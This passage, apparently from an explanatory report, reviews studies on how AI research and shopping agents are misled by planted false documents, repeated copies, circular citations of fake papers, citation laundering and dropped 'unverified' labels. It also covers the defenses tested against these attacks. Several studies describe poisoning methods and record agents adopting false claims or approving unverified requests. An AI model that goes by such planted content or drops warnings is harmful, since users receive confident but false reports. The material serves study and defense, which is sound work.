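Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested search agents that plan an investigation, run many searches and write a long report. For each of 100 research tasks, a tool called MisKnow-Agent invented one false conclusion and wrote documents supporting it. The documents varied in the apparent authority of the institution behind them and were styled as research papers, blog posts, news articles or forum posts. One false conclusion was that a nonexistent feature of the chemistry program Gaussian gave a 17.3% gain in accuracy, and its sources included a fictitious "MIT Quantum Simulation Center". The tool's instructions kept the writing quality the same at every level of authority.

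Five models with search tools then checked the documents, and Zhu and colleagues kept the 5,933 that all five classified as misleading. They added these to the sources available to seven systems. Six systems paired an open-source framework, DeerFlow or WebThinker, with one of three models, and the seventh was Google's Gemini Deep Research. They counted a report as adopting the false conclusion only if it endorsed that conclusion rather than just mentioning it.

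Without planted documents, none of the six open-source systems reached the false conclusion. With one planted document, they adopted it 54.7% of the time on average. Adding more documents made little difference; the average was 61.0% with three and 58.3% with five. Gemini Deep Research adopted the conclusion in 27% of cases with one document and 54% with three.

| What Zhu and colleagues varied | Average of six open-source systems | Gemini Deep Research |
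|---|---|---|
| Authority: high, medium, low | 61.0%, 57.7%, 46.2% | 54%, 46%, 8% |
| Style: paper, blog, news, post | 61.0%, 53.0%, 44.0%, 37.5% | 54%, 41%, 34%, 28% |
| Place in the search results: top, spread out, bottom | 66.2%, 65.5%, 64.5% | Not tested |
| Arrival: first search, during research, after the last search | 40.5%, 44.2%, 85.5% | Not tested |

For the open-source systems, looking like a research paper mattered more than coming from a prestigious institution. Content may explain part of that difference, because the paper-style documents gave more methodological detail, while the posts compressed the same claims into a few lines. Gemini Deep Research was far more sensitive to the institution and largely ignored the low-authority documents.

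A page's position in the results hardly mattered, so a low rank gave little protection once the page was listed. Timing mattered most. Further searching could turn up evidence against a document that arrived early, but no searching followed one that arrived just before the writing stage.

Zhu and colleagues kept only the documents that all five checking models flagged as false. Three of those models, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Intern-S1-Pro, also served as backend models for the open-source agents. They could identify a document as false when that was their whole task, but the research process did not reliably use that ability, and they adopted the document's conclusion when writing a report.

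Zhu and colleagues also split the adoption rate into two factors:

adoption rate = share of tasks where the agent retrieved a planted document × share of those where it adopted the conclusion

With Intern-S1-Pro, DeerFlow's rate was 94.0% × 80.9%, or 76%, and WebThinker's was 72.0% × 76.4%, or 55%. WebThinker did better mostly because it found the documents less often, rather than because it rejected them more often.

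Two defenses, both tested on DeerFlow, reduced the adoption of false claims. The first was a prompt that told the agent to treat information as unverified until a primary source or independent reliable sources supported it. It lowered adoption from between 60% and 76%, depending on the model, to between 37% and 57%. The second was another agent that checked the finished report claim by claim, which lowered adoption to between 20% and 58%. With both defenses, adoption ranged from 15% to 62%. The highest rate was for Intern-S1-Pro, which had lower adoption with either defense alone. The checking agent searched the same sources as the first agent, including the planted documents, so it could find the false claim again and take it as confirmation.

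The planted documents were false, so these rates do not carry over directly to a page like Norvane's. Some of the falsehoods should have been easy to catch, because the tool's instructions called for web addresses that would look obviously fake on inspection.

### What a label adds to a claim

*MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) varied the content of a false claim and its apparent source in the same experiment. The researchers took 10,932 multiple-choice medical questions and added a false sentence supporting a wrong option. The sentence appeared as a plain statement, a patient's own belief, or an extract from an official document such as a clinical guideline. Across 11 model configurations, it turned 51.5% of originally correct answers into wrong ones, and most of those switched to the option the sentence supported.

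The official framing overturned 69.5% of correct answers, the plain statement 65.2% and the patient's belief 18.5%. The models gave a claim less weight when its source looked weak, but attributing it to a guideline added only about four points over giving no source. If the same holds for product claims, a page that drops "the company said" gains nearly as much credibility with AI readers as one that adds a trusted name.

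Content mattered about as much as the source. Statements that sound like rules overturned the most correct answers. Invented exceptions to a medical rule overturned 64.1%, and altered numerical thresholds overturned 60.9%, while prominent but irrelevant details overturned only 20.9%.

These results seem to conflict with Schuster and colleagues' finding that models clearly prefer claims with sources. The difference is probably that the models in that study compared two rival claims, while these models saw only one. When Zhou and colleagues supplied a true statement for the right answer along with false ones for all the others, the share of overturned answers fell to 18.7%. A source label may matter most when a model has competing claims to compare.

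Zhou and colleagues tested two models with misleading context on their hardest questions. With search, the stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave up 16.1% of its correct answers, down from 81.5%, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still gave up 40.7%. A warning that the added context might be false lowered the share of correct answers given up by only 10 to 14 percentage points. Clinicians reviewed 89 responses to misleading context, and in 34 of them the model had relied on the false claim, answered wrongly and risked serious harm to a patient.

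### When deference is justified

AI readers have good reason to prefer institutions. Few readers can repeat a toxicology study, and a reader that gave a health agency no more weight than an anonymous post would be wrong more often. Schuster and colleagues hold that trust in institutions is generally good, but warn that lobbyists can capture institutions and that marginalized people are sometimes more credible than the official view. The experiments also support this preference. Gemini Deep Research gave little weight to low-authority sources, which kept its adoption rate at 8%, and the medical models were right to discount patients' mistaken beliefs.

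A name deserves deference to the extent that the organization would have stopped the claim if it were false. Suppose a newspaper's editors publish 80% of the true claims that reach them and 10% of the false ones. Publication then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 ÷ 0.1 = 8. Now suppose that one submission in ten arrives through a paid route that publishes everything. The ratio for a page under the newspaper's name becomes

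(0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1) ÷ (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.82 ÷ 0.19 ≈ 4.3

If half of the submissions are paid, the ratio is 1.6. A reader who can tell paid articles from edited ones can use a ratio of 8 for the edited ones and 1 for the paid ones. A reader who goes by the publication's name alone trusts paid articles too much and edited articles too little. Advertising rules that require labels help only if the label reaches the AI reader.

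A source's authority also depends on the subject, and models seem to have partly learned this. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) reports that they favor a leading language-research conference for papers on computational linguistics and a leading vision conference for papers on computer vision. But in its tests on real news stories, the models' selections depended largely on the source and less on the content.

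Shopping agents can defer too much to the sites they prefer. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, had 12 models search for products, hotels and research papers. They compared pairs in which one item met one more of the user's requirements than the other, counting only cases where the agent selected just one of the two. Agents chose the worse item 68% of the time when it came from a site the model preferred and the better item came from a site it disfavored, but only 2% of the time when the sites were reversed. Some of this could be sensible, since a preferred site may offer advantages that the requirements left out, such as easier returns. Yet swapping only the displayed sources of two products, with titles and descriptions unchanged, also changed which one the models chose.

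Missing information caused part of the preference. When a listing gave no price, agents sometimes reasoned that a favored shop is usually cheap. Adding the same suitable price to both listings weakened the preference by 3 to 28 points in all five models that Song and colleagues tested. Reputation is a reasonable substitute for a fact the reader can't get, but it should count for less once the fact is available.

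The Roundup review is harder to judge because a real journal published it under the names of real scientists. Before 2017, an AI reader would have had little reason to doubt it beyond the acknowledgments. After the emails came out, relying on it was no longer justified, although the article itself still looked the same as it had in 2000.

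## Manufactured consensus: many pages that share one origin

*Manufactured consensus* means publishing one claim on many pages so that readers mistake the pages for separate confirmations, and it doesn't require a false statement. When a distributor places Norvane's press release on a newspaper's website, the claim gains the credibility of one trusted name. If the release runs on five news sites, an AI reader looking for the fastest backup product finds five pages that agree, and it could accurately write that several outlets report a Norvane win. The same effect can arise unintentionally, since newspapers reprint one another's stories every day.

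### What a second page is worth

Agreement is persuasive because sources that gathered their information separately are unlikely to make the same mistake. In the example of the four restore tests, a win that the tester would have published either way has a likelihood ratio of 3. If five laboratories each run such a test and Norvane wins all five, a reader who started at even odds multiplies the ratios:

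odds = 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 to 1, a probability of 99.6%

Now suppose that one laboratory ran one test and four other sites reprinted its report. The reader has to ask what a reprint adds once the first page exists:

ratio of a reprint = P(reprint, if Norvane is better and the first page exists) ÷ P(reprint, if Norvane is worse and the first page exists)

A site that reprints whatever it receives would publish the page in both cases, so this ratio is 1. The odds stay at 3 to 1, a probability of 75%.

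| What the reader finds | Probability that Norvane is better, counting five wins | Probability, counting one win |
|---|---|---|
| Five pages about a win that the tester would have published either way | 99.6% | 75% |
| Five pages about a win that the maker picked from four tests | 87% | 59% |
| The pages in the first row, plus a separate test that the rival won | 98.8% | 50% |

In the second row, the maker would advertise one win if it had any, which lowers the ratio from 3 to 1.46. A reader who allows for this but still counts each page as separate evidence ends up at 87%, losing most of the benefit of the allowance. In the third row, the rival's win should exactly cancel Norvane's, but counting each copy separately still favors Norvane.

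Many real pages are neither copies nor fully independent. Five reviewers might each test Norvane, but on computers that its maker lent them. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a result that Clemen and Winkler published in 1985 for measurements whose errors follow a bell curve:

worth in independent reports = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Here k is the number of reports and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.5, five reviews are equivalent to 1.67 independent ones, and any number of reviews is equivalent to at most two.

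### Where the extra pages come from

Much of the repetition on the web is innocent. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 for near-copies. Their program compared the five-word sequences at the start of each article and linked 18.9% of the articles to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the archive and must have missed many copies.

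They then labeled 150 of the linked pairs. In 52, both outlets ran the same news agency story. Another 40 pairs came from newspapers with the same owner, 22 from syndication, eight from a shared press release and one from a site that republishes other outlets' work. The remaining 27 were false matches, such as two pages with the same login notice. Filtering out such boilerplate removed nearly all the false matches and left the overall share at 18.9%. Press releases accounted for only a small part of the copying, so an AI reader that treats every news page as an independent source would often be wrong even if nobody were trying to mislead it.

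Promoters can also supply seemingly independent sources themselves, as the GEO vendor that Liu and colleagues hired did with its 13 posts. Coordinated forum posts and customer reviews need not share any wording, and their only link may be whoever paid for them. A language model can turn one press release into ten articles that present the same facts in different sentences.

In many "best of" lists that look like independent comparisons, the publisher ranks itself first. *Self-promotional listicles analysis* (Wells, 2026), a study for the brand-tracking company Peec AI, examined 232,000 citations that six AI search products gave in response to a fixed set of software questions from December 2025 to February 2026. About 11% of the citations went to lists in which a company promoted its own product. The rate was 3.6% for ChatGPT, 10.3% for Google's AI Mode and 10.4% for Perplexity, and it showed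 no sustained decline over the 12 weeks.

This is a vendor's study of one market, which Wells chose because self-promotion is common there. All the citations appear to have gone to lists, so the 11% is probably a share of list citations, not of everything AI tools cite. Wells identified self-promotion by matching a site's domain name to a brand on its list, which would miss lists that companies paid others to publish. Part of the gap between platforms may come from a single publisher, because the software company Zapier supplied about 1% of the pages ChatGPT used and about 8% of those other platforms used. Seer Interactive's *The Listicle Window Is Closing in AI Search*, an agency's analysis of more than 2 million citations, found that citations of all lists had fallen by 30% in a month. Both findings can hold, since the total can shrink while the self-promotional share stays the same.

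An AI answer can also cite a page without recommending the company that published it. Lily Ray, in *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors* (2026), analyzed Google's AI Overviews for 100 questions about the best business software, on three dates between April and June. The answers cited self-promoting lists 323 times, and in 224 of those cases (69%) they did not recommend the company that had published the list. They often recommended better-known rivals on the list instead. For the best help desk software, for example, the answer cited a list in which Pylon ranked itself first, but it recommended Zendesk, Freshdesk and Help Scout, which were also on that list.

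Ray, who advises companies on search, believes that Google has changed how it treats these lists. The analysis has no figure from before the supposed change, and Google may never have recommended most of these little-known brands. Either way, the outcome is roughly what a careful reader would want. Pylon would rank itself first whether or not it was the best, so its own position has a ratio close to 1. Its inclusion of Zendesk is better evidence, since a company has little reason to praise a competitor unless the two have a deal. Ray reported in an earlier post, *Is Google Finally Cracking Down on Self-Promotional Listicles?*, that companies in the same industry increasingly agree to include one another in their lists.

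### Whether models count copies

To test how language models react to repetition, Metales and colleagues wrote 80 false claims about invented people, such as a false place of birth. They asked four models to judge whether each claim was true. Each model saw one report of the claim, or three, five or ten identical reports under the names of different invented newspapers. Some versions added a note that all the reports were reprints of one wire story and counted as one source. The table gives the share of claims that each model accepted.

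| Judge | One report | Three copies | Five copies | Ten copies | Three copies with note | Ten copies with note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 55% | 44% | 74% | 51% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 78% | 50% | 82% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 86% | 85% | 0% | 0% |

With no report, the judges accepted at most 1% of the claims. Adding two reprints with no new information made phi4 about four times as likely to accept a lie and Llama about twelve times as likely. The increase from one report to three was not statistically significant for either Gemini model. Flash had almost no room to rise, since it accepted nearly everything after one report. The two small models became less likely to accept a claim as the number of copies rose from three to ten. Phi4's drop was partly because some of its answers ran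 past the length limit without a verdict, but the rest is unexplained.

The judges had no way to tell true claims about invented people from false ones, and they accepted both at nearly the same rates. Their error was therefore to grow more confident after seeing copies of the same report. When phi4 could also answer "unsure", it chose that answer for 68% of the claims after one report and 4% after three copies.

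The newspapers' names mattered too. Llama accepted 71% of the claims when the three copies came from different outlets and none when they all came from one. For phi4, the figures were 90% and 62%. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded more to wording, accepting 76% of the claims after three identical reports and all of them after three differently worded ones. Different wording is a reasonable sign of separate reporting when people write the articles, but it means much less now that a model can reword an article in seconds.

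Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, tested whether models are swayed more by different web pages or by reworded copies of one page. Four models saw up to ten passages that contradicted their initial answers to disputed yes-or-no questions. The passages came either from different pages or from GPT-4o's rewordings of one page. All four models changed their answers more often for the rewordings. Qwen3-32B, for example, did so 73.7% of the time, compared with 67.3% for different pages. The rewordings may also have been easier to follow than the original web text, and the comparison doesn't separate that from the effect of repetition. The models changed their answers less often when they began with one passage on each side. Schuster and colleagues found that a weak source, when repeated, could outweigh a stronger one.

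### An experiment in which extra publishers added nothing

In *Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, Boots (2026) found that an AI agent was not significantly more likely to mark an unsupported claim as verified when it came from several publishers instead of one. The agent wrote short briefs about events or equipment in a simulated network where every agent used the small model Qwen3-4B. It received three reports that all relied on the same unsupported claim. It wrongly marked the claim as verified in 45 of 60 cases when one publisher had written all three reports and in 47 of 60 when they came from several publishers, a difference of 3.3 percentage points (adjusted p = 1.00).

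The agent already accepted the claim so often that extra publishers had little room to raise the rate. It accepted the claim on all 30 event briefs even with one publisher, so only the 30 equipment briefs could show an increase. Acceptance there rose from 15 to 17, which is too small a difference to tell from chance, and the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. In the other experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash also accepted every claim, whether the three copies came from one outlet or three.

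The two experiments also made different comparisons. Boots showed the agent three reports in both conditions, whereas the largest jumps for Llama and phi4 came when the number of reports rose from one to three. Boots does not conclude that the agent resisted the apparent agreement, and notes that a high error rate with one publisher is already a serious weakness. Extra planted documents also had little added effect on the open-source research agents that Zhu and colleagues tested, because a single one already misled them more than half the time. Extra pages probably matter most for AI readers that would doubt the first one.

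### Telling a model that the pages share a source

The note about the wire story affected the four judges very differently. Llama and phi4 mostly ignored it. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every claim that came with the note, including true ones, although it accepted 64% of the false claims after a single report without a note. Three copies of one story should count as one report, so Pro was treating the note as a warning instead of counting sources. Flash came closest to counting correctly with three copies (79% acceptance, against 93% for one report), but its acceptance fell to 20% with ten. A provenance table that listed each report's outlet and original source, without any instruction, affected Pro similarly, worked better than the note on Flash and Llama, and had no effect on phi4.

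A model that can recognize a shared source may still count the pages drawn from it as independent evidence. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, tested this with medical papers, where one clinical trial often produces several publications. For a claim about a migraine drug, GPT-5.5 was given the main paper from one trial and asked which of two further papers came from a different trial. It chose correctly ten times out of ten. When asked in separate requests to weigh the evidence for the claim, it marked the second paper from the original trial as independent support five times out of five. The result was the same for two other drugs. GPT-5.5 gave exact repeats no extra weight in all 45 calls, but it did not discount a paper with a new title, new wording and new details from the same patients. Two articles about Norvane could pose the same problem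 if one covered restore times, the other covered lost files, and both drew on the test with six machines.

For two further medical claims, Krishna and colleagues gave the models trial identifiers and told them to combine papers by trial. For each claim, GPT-5.5's error fell from four calls in five to none, and it still counted the trial that really was separate. Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B made the error every time, with or without the instruction. The experiment shows that the gap exists but not how common it is, because it covers only a few selected claims and repeated calls show only how stable a model's answer is.

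A simpler instruction is to count each source once, and Shao and colleagues calculated what is lost by doing so. They designed a puzzle with an exact answer. A hidden fact is either true or false, and two sources each issue three reports about it. Each report is right 65% of the time. Reports from the same source range from independent to identical, depending on how strongly their errors are correlated. The table shows how much weight three agreeing reports from one source deserve and how much Claude Haiku 5.5 gave them. The probabilities assume even odds beforehand and no reports from the other source.

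| Correlation within a source | Worth of three agreeing reports, in independent reports | Probability that they are right | Weight given by Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 86% | 3.9 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 74% | 2.6 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 69% | 2.2 |
| 1 (copies) | 1 | 65% | 2.9 |

Counting each source once is correct in the last row but discards evidence in the others. A laboratory that tests Norvane three separate times learns more than one that tests it once, even though all three reports carry the laboratory's name.

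The instruction therefore helped some models and hurt others. Without it, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol matched the exact probability almost every time. With it, they followed the rule even when the reports were independent, and their answers in those cases were off by about 21 percentage points (root mean square). Haiku overcounted without the instruction, so adding it cut Haiku's typical error on copies from about 18 points to 3, but raised its error on independent reports from about 12 points to 21. A note that explained dependence in general terms, without a counting rule, did almost no harm to any of the four commercial models, though it helped Haiku less than the counting instruction did at correlations of 0.6 and 1.

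The puzzle includes how reliable and how correlated the reports are, but no web page does. When Shao and colleagues withheld the numbers behind the correlation and described it only in words, Opus and Sol matched the exact answer in 319 and 435 of 998 cases, compared with all 998 when the numbers were given. This follow-up was exploratory, and other conditions also changed. Still, it suggests that the strongest models can do the arithmetic and that finding out where the pages came from is harder for an AI reader.

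### Removing copies before judging

If a model cannot discount copies reliably, a program can remove them first. Metales and colleagues simulated a system that keeps training on news and uses a judge to decide which claims to learn. Each copied lie had one original report and ten reprints. The judge saw either all the reports or only the earliest from each group that the program had linked as copies. When copies were removed, the acceptance rate across the four judges fell by 10 to 24 percentage points for copied lies and by at most 4.2 points for truths.

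The gains were limited because the program finds only 92% of lightly edited reprints. With ten reprints, the chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%, and a missed reprint looks like a second source. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained the least because it usually accepted the first report.

Simple counting did worse than any judge. A rule that accepted a claim after three reports accepted every copied lie but only a quarter of the true claims, because most true stories came from only one or two original reports.

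Comparing text also fails completely once someone rewords the copies. Three language models each rewrote 200 articles, and the program linked none of the 600 to their originals. Metales and colleagues therefore tried an *entity-novelty test*, which ignores wording and looks at names, places, dates, numbers and quotations:

novelty = items in the later report that are absent from the earlier one ÷ all items in the later report

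A journalist who covers an event independently usually reports a new witness or figure, while a rewrite tends to repeat the old ones. The test treats a report as a copy if its novelty is below 0.4. It caught 81% to 91% of the rewrites, depending on which model wrote them, and wrongly flagged one of 100 pairs of independent reports. A reworded Norvane release that contained only the same two restore times and six machines would have a novelty of zero.

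The test works mainly on machine rewrites. When journalists had reworked an agency story or a press release, it recognized only 11 of 63 cases (17%), because they had usually added names and figures of their own. It also caught fewer rewrites when the rewriting model had instructions to add invented details. The test counts names without analyzing the claims about them, so it cannot distinguish a report that confirms a claim from one that denies it. Ordinary word-overlap scores and the best embedding model separated rewrites from independent reports about equally well.

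In their most realistic test, Metales and colleagues inserted invented claims into 15,084 real news articles and ran both detectors.

| How the lie spread | phi4, all reports | phi4, copies removed | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, copies removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reprints | 57% | 9% | 56% | 7% |
| Rewrites | 67% | 14% | 62% | 9% |
| Rewrites with invented details | 67% | 34% | 62% | 25% |
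| Two sources that agreed on the lie | 62% | 61% | 30% | 30% |

The first row makes the method look better than it is, because the researchers had used the same text detector to find the groups of reprints. The rewrites do not have this problem, though they all came from 20 original articles. Both judges also accepted fewer true claims once the copies were removed. The loss was only 2.4 points for phi4 but 10 points for Llama, which had accepted many true claims, like the false ones, because copies repeated them. A reader that removes copies needs another way to confirm a true story that only one outlet has investigated.

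Knowing which pages derive from which also helps after someone corrects the original. In Boots's network, all 12 agents received a correction, and some versions of it also named the later reports that had relied on the bad source. Naming them lowered the share of decisions that stayed wrong from 14.4% to 8.1%, and agents repaired 36 of 63 faulty reports instead of 16. The longer notice may have helped for other reasons, such as drawing attention to the right pages. These results are a reason for an AI reader that remembers earlier research to store each claim with its root source.

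Removing copies has no effect on the last row of the table, where two sources agree on a lie and each writes its own report. Paid forum posts and reviews belong in that row. Metales and colleagues suggest using the signals that journalists use, such as agency credits, ownership and publication times. These could expose a cluster of posts that appeared within an hour of one another, but they will reveal little about reviewers recruited one at a time. When an AI reader can't establish that such posts had separate origins, the cautious approach is to count the whole group as one interested source and look for a test by someone outside the group.

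## Circular citation: pages that support one another

In *circular citation*, each page cites another page as its source, and the references eventually lead back to where they started. Copies of a press release, by contrast, usually don't cite one another. A reader who follows one reference in the circle finds a page that contains the claim, so the claim seems to have support. Every reference can be accurate even if nobody has tested the claim.

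### Woozles and Brazilian aardvarks

Researchers call a related problem the *Woozle effect*, after a story in which Winnie-the-Pooh and Piglet walk around a clump of trees following their own tracks, which multiply with each lap. The sociologist Richard Gelles described the effect in a 1980 review of research on family violence. One study reports a finding with qualifications, a second cites it without them, and later authors cite both as if they were separate evidence.

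The Woozle effect needs only a chain of careless references, but a Wikipedia article can also end up citing a source that repeated the article's own claim. In July 2008 Dylan Breves, a student in New York, added a made-up nickname to the article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon. According to Eric Randall's 2014 account in The New Yorker, the name "Brazilian aardvark" then spread to British newspapers and a university press book. The Wikipedia article eventually cited a 2010 Telegraph story as evidence, so anyone who checked the reference would have found the name in a national newspaper.

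### Tracing a loop

Suppose the claim that Norvane restores data faster than its rival appears on four pages. A graph can show their references, with a point for each page and an arrow from each page to whatever it cites for that claim.

| Page | What it cites for the claim | Does it report an observation of its own? |
|---|---|---|
| The maker's press release, March | The maker's website, "for details" | No |
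| A newspaper item, April | The press release | No |
| A reference page on backup products, May | The newspaper | No |
| The maker's website, updated in June | The reference page | No |

An AI reader can trace the claim as follows:

1. Start a list with the page that it found first.
2. Note whether that page reports an observation, such as a test, an interview or an examined record.
3. Open whatever the page cites for this claim, add it to the list and make the same note.
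4. When a reference leads to a page already on the list, stop following that reference.
5. When no unopened references remain, count the separate observations. Two pages that describe the same test count once.

A reader who starts at the reference page and follows the citations opens the newspaper item, the press release and the maker's website, which refers back to the reference page. None of the four pages reports an observation. The claim originates in the press release, which contains only the maker's own assertion, and the other three pages add nothing to it.

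If the maker's website also linked to a report of its six-machine test, there would be one observation, and it would come from an interested party that had hidden three others. The number of observations matters more than whether the pages form a loop. Two laboratories that each test Norvane and cite each other's results form a harmless loop, because it contains two observations.

Checking only one link doesn't expose the loop, because each of the four pages links to a page that does contain the claim. Following two links from the reference page leads to the press release, where a reader can see the maker's interest but not that the test is missing. A reader has to open the other three pages to see that the links form a loop. With a limit of two links, a reader can't tell the loop from a longer chain of citations. A careful reader would then report the number of observations as unknown instead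 of assuming that a later page contains one.

Comparing dates is a quick way to spot a citation loop. At least one page in any loop must cite something newer than itself, because references that led only to older material could never return to the start. In the example, the March release relies on support that the website gained only in June, and the Wikipedia article had used the coati's nickname for two years before the Telegraph story existed. Archived copies or a page's edit history can reveal such a citation, although many sites have neither.

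### Agents in loops of fake papers

In *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how agents respond to such loops. They inserted fake papers that cited one another in loops of two, three or five into a fixed copy of a real citation database with 9,878 scientific papers. Agents had to review the literature on a topic, with at most ten tool calls per task to search for papers, open them and list their references. The table gives the share of runs in which an agent entered a loop by opening a fake paper.

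| Developer | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 94.6% | GPT-5.2: 51.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 25.3% | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 58.0% |
| Alibaba | Qwen2.5-72B: 96.1% | Qwen3.5-397B: 99.0% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3: 74.7% | DeepSeek-V3.2: 71.4% |
| Meta | Llama-3-70B: 5.6% | Not tested |
| Moonshot | Not tested | Kimi K2.5: 83.9% |

The overall rate was 59.1% for the older models and 72.7% for the newer ones, but the difference comes from Llama-3, which entered few loops because it rarely used the tools. It opened a paper and followed the references in only eight of its 450 runs, and it entered a loop in seven of those. Without Llama-3, the older models also average 72.7%.

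Opening a fake paper isn't necessarily a mistake, since an agent may have to open a paper to judge it, so what the agent does next is more informative. Zhan and colleagues sorted 2,308 runs of the older models. Agents avoided the fake papers in 41.5% of runs, opened at least one without coming back to it in 27.0%, and came back once in 30.6%. They circled repeatedly in only 0.9%, so the "infinite loops" in the study's abstract were rare, partly because the agents had so few steps.

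In nearly a third of runs, an agent returned to a fake paper it had already seen, which is enough information to detect a loop, but agents did not always use it. In one published example, Qwen2.5 was looking for the most influential papers on Adam, a standard method for training neural networks. It went around a loop once, then listed a fake survey first among its key papers and reported high confidence. The study's main measures, loop entry and wasted steps, don't show how often agents ended up relying on a fake paper.

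Fake papers attributed to leading journals or conferences caught agents in 55.4% of runs, compared with 26.4% for those with obviously invented venues. Zhan and colleagues argue that resisting false content and avoiding loops are unrelated skills, because a statistical model trained to predict one kind of failure was barely better than chance at predicting the other. Results from the newer models support this less, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 adopted the fewest false claims in a separate test and also entered the fewest loops. However, five models are too few to settle the question.

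Two defenses cut entry into loops from 48.5% to zero. One filtered out text with unusual wording, and the other told the agent to scrutinize what its tools returned. But the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed fell from 83% to 48% with the filter and to 54% with the instruction. Neither defense kept a list of the papers an agent had opened. Checking each new paper against such a list would detect any completed loop without judging the text, and should have little effect on ordinary tasks.

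### Linked pages about one product

Cross-references can benefit a promoter even when they don't form a complete loop. In *EcoGEO*, Ye, Mao and colleagues (2026) invented a product for each of a set of shopping questions. They wrote six pages about each product, styled as an official site, a review, an expert article, a news report, a forum thread and social media posts. All six came from one product description, and none rested on observation of a real product. In the linked version, a buying guide led to the six pages, which referred to one another. Agents saw one planted result alongside nine real ones from Google.

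On 64 questions, GPT-5.1 recommended the product 35.9% of the time with a single page, 39.1% with six unlinked pages and 67.2% with the linked set. The linked set also did best with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen-3.6-27B, and on a second collection of 121 questions. The linked set differed from the unlinked pages in other ways, including the buying guide itself, so the links may not explain the whole gap.

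A second experiment isolated the effect of the links by making GPT-5.1 open the same entry page first, with or without them. Adding links to the buying guide raised recommendations from 76.6% to 89.1% on the 64 questions and from 70.2% to 93.4% on the 121. The agent also searched for the product by name slightly less often, perhaps because it could reach more material without searching, which gave it fewer chances to find an outside view.

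When the entry page was a review, adding links raised recommendations from 75.0% to 82.8% on the 64 questions, even though GPT-5.1 never opened any of them. The visible references may have made the review look better supported. But the difference is only five questions, and Ye and colleagues did not repeat their runs or test for statistical significance.

Searching beyond the linked pages helps less when the claim already looks confirmed. Bi and colleagues planted pages that made the same false claim in different ways, from a bare assertion to a version with ratings, certifications and user feedback. They told ten agents to be cautious. At every level, the agents looked for independent evidence and opened a new, unplanted page in about 17% of cases. But they endorsed the fake brand in 38.6% of cases when the claim had apparent corroboration, compared with 28.6% for the bare assertion. Chen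 and colleagues also tried a planted chain of citations as one of their attacks on search agents.

### Sound-looking citations to poor sources

Research reports written by AI can also mislead readers, who see a citation before they see its source. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 34 studies, describes *citation laundering*, in which an unreliable page gets into an agent's search results, the agent cites it in a polished report, and the citation makes the page's claim look credible.

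The survey's main example is WARP, an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues changed about 13 words on a single page of user posts. Agents already retrieved the page often, so the attackers did not need to get it into the search results. After the edit, three open-source report-writing systems retrieved the page in 57% to 76% of runs and cited it in 38% to 51% of reports.

A citation is sound only if the cited page contains the claim and whoever wrote the page had grounds for it. AI answers often fail the first condition. A 2023 audit by Liu, Zhang and Liang, which the survey cites, found that citations fully supported only about half of the sentences in AI search answers. Citation-checking tools look for such failures. In citation laundering, the cited page contains the claim but its writer had no grounds for it, so a tool that compares each sentence with its source will approve it. Luo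 and colleagues list this as a known weakness of such tools.

Long reports are harder to check by hand. If a report has 40 citations, one of them to the reference page on Norvane, a reader who checks five at random has a 12.5% chance (5 ÷ 40) of picking that one. Even then, the reader would find the claim on the page, with a newspaper cited as its source.

### How the word "unverified" gets lost

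An agent that notices a weak source still has to carry the warning through to its answer. In larger systems, one model reads the pages, another summarizes them, and a third writes or decides. Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, measured what happens to a warning as it passes between models. In the experiments, which concern permissions rather than products, one model passes on a request with a claim, labeled "unverified", that somebody has authorized it, and the last model decides whether to approve the request.

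Ordinary summaries lost the meaning of the label 10% to 13% of the time, and shorter notes for an agent's memory lost it 36% to 90% of the time, depending on the model. These losses happened without an attack, when the models were shortening text and the label looked expendable. Without the label, approval of risky requests rose from 5% to 60% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 9% to 98% for Qwen2.5-14B. Some other models approved nearly everything even with the label.

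Labeling a claim "unverified" was a stronger safeguard than naming its source. Qwen2.5-14B approved 16% of requests with the label "unverified" and 87% with "requester-reported". If the same holds for product claims, writing "the company said" may not be enough to make a model cautious about Norvane.

A better summarizer kept the warning's wording 98% of the time instead of 59%, but approval by the two models tested fell by only about 10 points. The summaries often stated the authorization as fact and moved the caveat to the end, where it no longer clearly applied to the claim. Telling the last model to reject unverified claims fixed the problem for two of the models tried in that role, made a third more sensitive to the missing label, and led a fourth to refuse many legitimate requests.

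Caveats can also count against honest writers. In the study by Zhan and colleagues, models wrongly rejected 14.5% of true claims with cautious wording ("results suggest") and 6.8% of confidently worded ones. Cautious wording did not help models catch false claims. Each group had only about 15 claims per model, so chance may explain part of the gap.

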